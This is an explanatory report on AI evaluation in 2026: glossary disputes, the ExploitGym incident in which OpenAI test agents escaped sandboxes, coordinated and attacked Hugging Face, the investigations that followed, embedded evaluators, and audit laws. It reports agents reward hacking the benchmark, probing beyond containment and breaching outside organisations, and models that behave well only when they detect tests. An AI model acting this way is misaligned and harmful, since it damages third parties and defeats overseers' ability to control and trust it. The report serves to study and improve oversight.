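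The meaning of elicitation also changed between the network's two publications. In February, it meant testing a model's best performance, as opposed to its performance in expected real-world use. By July, the glossary stated that elicitation doesn't always mean looking for the upper limit. An evaluator might instead adjust the prompts until the model performs as it would for an ordinary customer. Anyone who reports having "elicited" a capability now has to add what level of performance they were aiming for.

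The network treats a model's recognition of a test as a challenge to external validity, a concept borrowed from measurement research, because the clues that reveal the test are unlikely to be present in ordinary use. Frontier-evals groups often worry more about deliberate sandbagging. The network's wording lets an evaluator report evaluation awareness without deciding whether the model intended anything. The network also covers evaluation awareness in a section on debugging, alongside software faults and badly configured models. Unlike a software bug, which stays fixed until somebody changes the code, evaluation awareness may persist after a test is repaired, because a model that has learned to recognise tests may recognise the new version too.

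### Disputes settled and disputes left out

The International Network settled at least one disagreement, over whether to keep test conditions constant, as benchmark builders do, or tailor prompts to each model, as frontier-evals groups do. It separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator scores them. The scoring should be the same for every model. The prompt and settings may differ between models if the aim is to learn what each model is capable of, but should stay the same if the aim is to find out which model responds better to a given prompt.

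This rule would allow both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, as long as the report stated the purpose of each. Neither side has to give up its method, and each can see why the other uses a different one.

Most of the harder disputes fall outside the document's scope. It does not cover:

- red-teaming
- tests of AI agents
- judgements by specialists of whether a model works at a professional level
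- tests of a model's propensities
- human uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, a new kind of test that the network describes only as emerging

It also leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results. Leaving out interpretation is especially convenient because a benchmark builder, a regulator and a measurement researcher can all follow the same instructions for running a test and still disagree as much as before about what it means.

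Starting this way is reasonable because new evaluation companies will probably begin with automated tests of existing models, and they need help now. Agreeing on how to save logs and label versions prevents mistakes even if nobody has settled what counts as harm. The network also warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to favor whatever software can grade easily, and recommends combining it with other methods.

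These exclusions leave the guidance thinnest where governments most need it. A regulator who wonders whether a model will help someone make a weapon, or will break into other computers while acting as an agent, needs several of the excluded tests. Evaluation awareness also distorts propensity tests the most, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass. The document explains how to report signs of awareness in ability tests but defers the more worrying case of propensity tests.

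The February statement described more openly what remained unsettled. Members and companies had not agreed on whether evaluations should begin with a "risk model", a theory of how the quality being measured could lead to harm. Some outside evaluators start with one, while people who run public benchmarks often have no particular harm in mind. The other open questions were what evaluators should do first when resources are short, which information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete system instead of a model alone.

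UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three institutes have since published answers. France recommends asking which decision the evaluation will inform and starting with a light test. Canada favours as much openness as possible but would withhold material such as working jailbreaks and test questions about weapons. Singapore discusses how to build realistic tests of complete systems. Each answer comes from one institute, and the list includes no answers on risk models or report templates.

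The wording of NIST's research questions suggests that some agreement is spreading without a committee. The agency asks how the concept of AI-driven productivity can be "systematized and measured", which is close to language that Wallach and colleagues took from political science. It has also asked how well test results predict what happens after a product is released. Engineers and measurement researchers can work on that question together even if they disagree about what an evaluation is.

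The network plans to address AI agents next. For now, it refers people who test agents to AI 800-2, which was still a draft, and to a protocol by METR.

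## The 2026 test incidents and the demand for outside auditors

The international network of AI institutes published its testing guide in July 2026 and left AI agents for later. That same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other developers then disclosed incidents. By the end of November, two AI companies, the White House and several US states had promised or required outside checking, though they did not all mean the same kind of checking.

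### How a benchmark led to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a particular flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents away from the internet and each other.

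Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The investigators attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI.

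Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to inspect the record of their work and reject any flag obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents entered Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this grader. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

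Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. It had pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July. The company made the connection to the intrusion the next day and acknowledged its part on 21 July. One of its teams had seen agents reach the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July had not understood what the agents were doing.

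Anthropic's Claude models also reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and got into the systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), traced the incidents to misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Other incidents involved the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. OpenAI described these as separate from its own, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

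### What people called it

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and described an "end to end" attack "by an autonomous AI agent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The two statements are compatible, since one company's AI agent can attack another company without anyone intending it, but they don't settle who should pay for the damage.

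OpenAI described the incident in the vocabulary of AI safety research. It called the agents' actions "misaligned" with their tasks and identified "reward hacking" as a main cause, meaning the agents had looked for unintended ways to earn a high score. It also called the incident a "warning shot" and referred to dangerous actions "that no human directed". This description is accurate but incomplete, because people at OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, launched the agents and run the tests without the monitoring software the company used elsewhere. OpenAI admits this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

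OpenAI's own technical report is blunter and titles one chapter "Hugging Face Intrusion"; "intrusion" was the word Hugging Face had used. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the signals OpenAI had missed.

The agents also got into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. Willison quotes Modal's chief technology officer, who blamed a "rogue agent" and stressed that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform. Newspapers also used the word, as in the *New York Times* headline saying that OpenAI's models "Went Rogue and Attacked a Digital Library". The agents were trying far too hard to pass the test that OpenAI had given them, whereas "rogue" suggests that they had turned against their instructions.

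Transcripts published in August contradict Fortune's (2026) July report that the models were "not explicitly hacking" and may not even have thought of their work as cheating. One agent described attacking an outside company as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while a few others refused to take part because they considered it unethical. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, separate the motive from the act by using "cheat" for what the agents did to the benchmark and "attack" or "hack" for what they did to Hugging Face.

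In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Safety researchers normally use "loss of control" for a future in which people can no longer restrain AI, but Bonta applied it to OpenAI's management of its own software, which a court can examine.

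| Word | Used by or about | Who or what seems at fault | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, intrusion | Hugging Face | An attacker | A police report and stronger defences |
| Breach | Axios | Whoever failed to keep the system secure | Containing the damage and telling those affected |
| Cheating | Wijk and colleagues | The agents, and a test with impossible tasks | Repairing the test and studying the agents' motives |
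| Reward hacking, misalignment | OpenAI | The model's training | Better training and monitoring |
| Rogue agent | Modal | The agent, as opposed to the platform | Restraining the agent |
| Misconfiguration | Anthropic's incidents | Whoever set up the test | Correcting the settings |
| Loss of control | California's attorney general | The company's management | A lawsuit |

"Misconfiguration" is the mildest of these words, and using it can end an inquiry too early. If an engineer leaves a test environment connected to the internet, correcting the setting prevents the same accident but doesn't explain why a model that found the connection went on to enter somebody else's computers. To address both problems, OpenAI has isolated its sandboxes more strictly and is training models to stop and report when a task appears impossible.

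It is uncertain how far such behaviour depends on the test conditions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and harness. A test that OpenAI had designed to measure capability had revealed a propensity to try to compromise infrastructure. The lower rate is OpenAI's own finding, and it offers outside organisations little reassurance as long as developers keep testing models without those protections.

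### Permission and notification

A security red team normally has written permission that lists the systems it may attack. Hugging Face had given no such permission. ExploitGym had a scoring rule that resembled this kind of limit. It told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure, but OpenAI's grader didn't enforce it.

Before 2026, evaluators could assume that they didn't need permission from outsiders, because a model in a sealed sandbox would never reach them. This was reasonable for a weak model, but it depended entirely on the sandbox containing the model, and OpenAI's agents got out by combining previously unknown software flaws.

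Practices for notifying outside parties were also only partly established. By 8 July, OpenAI had told JFrog, which makes some of the software the agents had exploited, about one flaw, following the computer security custom of coordinated disclosure. It had no comparable routine for detecting when its own tests had harmed someone. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop a run. For the most serious alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

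Dubach noticed that the published reports kept changing. OpenAI later added, for example, that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services. Dubach accepts corrections but wants each one dated and explained, so readers can see what a company knew at the time.

### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on the terms of their investigation. It covered seven questions, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. The terms excluded the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repairs. METR took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important.

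The visit was supposed to last two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, returned twice and eventually had about 1,300. To check how complete the collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

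Nobody could read so much text in six days, so the investigators analysed it with GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access. Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

They praised OpenAI for the access they received. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and edited the report. Even unpaid investigators have a reason to be tactful if they depend on developers to invite them.

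METR has proposed that in later investigations, outsiders also trace a model's behaviour to the training that produced it and judge whether the planned repairs would work. METR estimates that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI. With this access, evaluators who usually see only a finished model could watch its training and question the people responsible.

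Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025 and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had meanwhile published an open letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, setting minimum conditions for this kind of work. They wanted control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture would have trouble meeting.

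Two people familiar with the negotiations over publication told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The developers feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic disputed part of this account, saying that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

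Employees also have reasons to be cautious. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI denied this. One of the two reported that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders, and embedded evaluators learn much less when staff are afraid to talk to them.

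OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. ITPro describes the assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
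- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire, whose work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment.

Critics compared this with Altman's promise of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation.

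In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that OpenAI had picked good evaluators and deserved credit for acting without being forced to. But he noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and had not mentioned Altman's pledge, which went much further than the accord.

### "Audit", "verification" and "independent"

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it doesn't specify how to carry out the reviews.

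The "or" in that phrase gives companies a wide choice. An auditor compares an organisation with a stated standard, while an evaluator may test a model without such a standard. A company could hire accountants, who might never run the model, to check that its staff follow the safety policy it wrote, or it could hire METR to find out whether the model conceals misbehaviour. Either would appear to satisfy the accord.

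Several states have gone further. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares these states' laws with the proposals before Congress. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets particular requirements. This is close to what NIST calls verification, as opposed to validation, so an IVO could confirm that the pharmacy's chatbot meets its specification without checking whether the specification suits the customers.

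| Text | Who has to act | Outside check | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | An auditor or evaluator assesses safety practices | Not defined |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | An audit concerned with catastrophic risks | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want the state to designate them as IVOs | Verification, which no developer has to buy | Applicants must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
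| Connecticut HB 5222 | Companies that choose to take part | A pilot with up to five IVOs | The state selects the IVOs |

Of the three states, only Illinois requires developers to submit to a check. California's SB 813 creates a supply of approved verifiers but no demand for them. A second California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut rewards verification by letting a verified company use the result as supporting evidence if it is sued.

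A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. According to Kalkar and colleagues, that draft would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control. That threshold is far below the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind in 2023, but it would still exclude a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to one customer at a time, or a hiring tool that rejects applicants because of their names.

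The word "audit" also implies a settled standard, which many of these bills acknowledge does not exist for AI systems or for the organisations that check them. An Illinois auditor in 2028 will have to borrow criteria, perhaps from the developer's own safety framework. In that case the audit would be useful for checking whether the company had kept its promises, but would provide little evidence about whether those promises were adequate.

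On 27 July, NIST announced a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This approach does not depend on access to the developer. PYMNTS links the programme to the Hugging Face incident, but secret test data keeps test questions from leaking into training data and would not have contained OpenAI's agents. NIST is starting with quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, and warns that publishing a result does not mean the government approves of the product.

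### Who is qualified to check?

An evaluator needs to know a lot about a developer's systems without depending on the developer's goodwill. Kalkar and colleagues think the present arrangements don't provide that independence, because developers choose their evaluators and often pay them. They compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating.

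Suppose each of four evaluators has a 20% chance of approving a model with a serious flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated. A developer that can approach them in turn until one approves has about a 59% chance of getting the model approved (1 − 0.8⁴). If an outside body picks a single evaluator, the chance is 20%.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a compulsory fund. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of work, regardless of its findings. Evaluators could not sell repairs or advice to companies they assess. Goodfire's work at OpenAI might break this rule, since it is supposed to help OpenAI's researchers debug their models.

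For the pharmacy's chatbot, the process would begin with a written plan stating the question, the version of the system and the evidence required. The model's developer would supply information about training and safeguards, and the pharmacy chain would supply complaints and records of use. If either refused, an arbitrator would settle the dispute. The evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so neither company could pass by withholding documents. The public would see a short statement of the result and its limits. The result would not apply to a later version of the model or to a hospital using the same model.

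This plan needs institutions that don't exist yet, including bodies to certify evaluators and to check whether their methods work. They would also have to work quickly. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading laboratories release a model about every two months, and a dispute over access could last longer than that. All four work for organisations that study or conduct AI evaluation, and a law that covered everyday uses of AI would probably bring such organisations more work. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but they want other evaluators to declare interests of this kind.

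A separate fund would not change who the evaluators are. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation that Kalkar and colleagues quote, found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of AI companies, and warned of an ideological "monoculture". Evaluators who think alike may worry about the same risks and overlook the same failures. In the earlier example, requiring all four evaluators to approve the flawed model would reduce the chance of a mistake from 20% to 0.16% if they erred independently, but the chance would stay at 20% if they all shared the same blind spot.

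The case for relying on this small circle is that few other people can do the work. In a survey for the state of Virginia, participants rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. The Hugging Face investigation supports this view. An accountant would have struggled to reconstruct what 1,200 agents had done from more than a million message fragments. The investigators also had to understand the benchmark well enough to see why the agents focused so heavily on its grader.

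People in the circle do criticise developers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from one of its models automating research was very low. This is good evidence that social ties don't prevent disagreement, but weaker evidence against a monoculture, because METR and Anthropic already agreed that automated research was a risk worth a long report.

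Hiring from outside the circle can bring its own conflicts of interest, as Anthropic's choice of Accenture shows. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation but belongs to the same professional world. Accenture's consultants are more distant from that world, but their firm does business with Anthropic. Strict rules on conflicts would reduce the supply of evaluators. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would prevent someone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, even though comparing laboratories is one of the things an outsider could do best.

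Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixed teams, in which people who understand models work with specialists in medicine, education or disability. They also suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do, to find out who notices faults. That would replace part of the argument about credentials with evidence. For example, an experienced METR researcher and a newcomer from Accenture could examine the same transcripts containing known faults, and the fund's administrator could see how many each missed.

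Most testing is still done in-house. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in mid-November that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still did much of it themselves. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. At the present rate, each leading laboratory will have released several more models by then.
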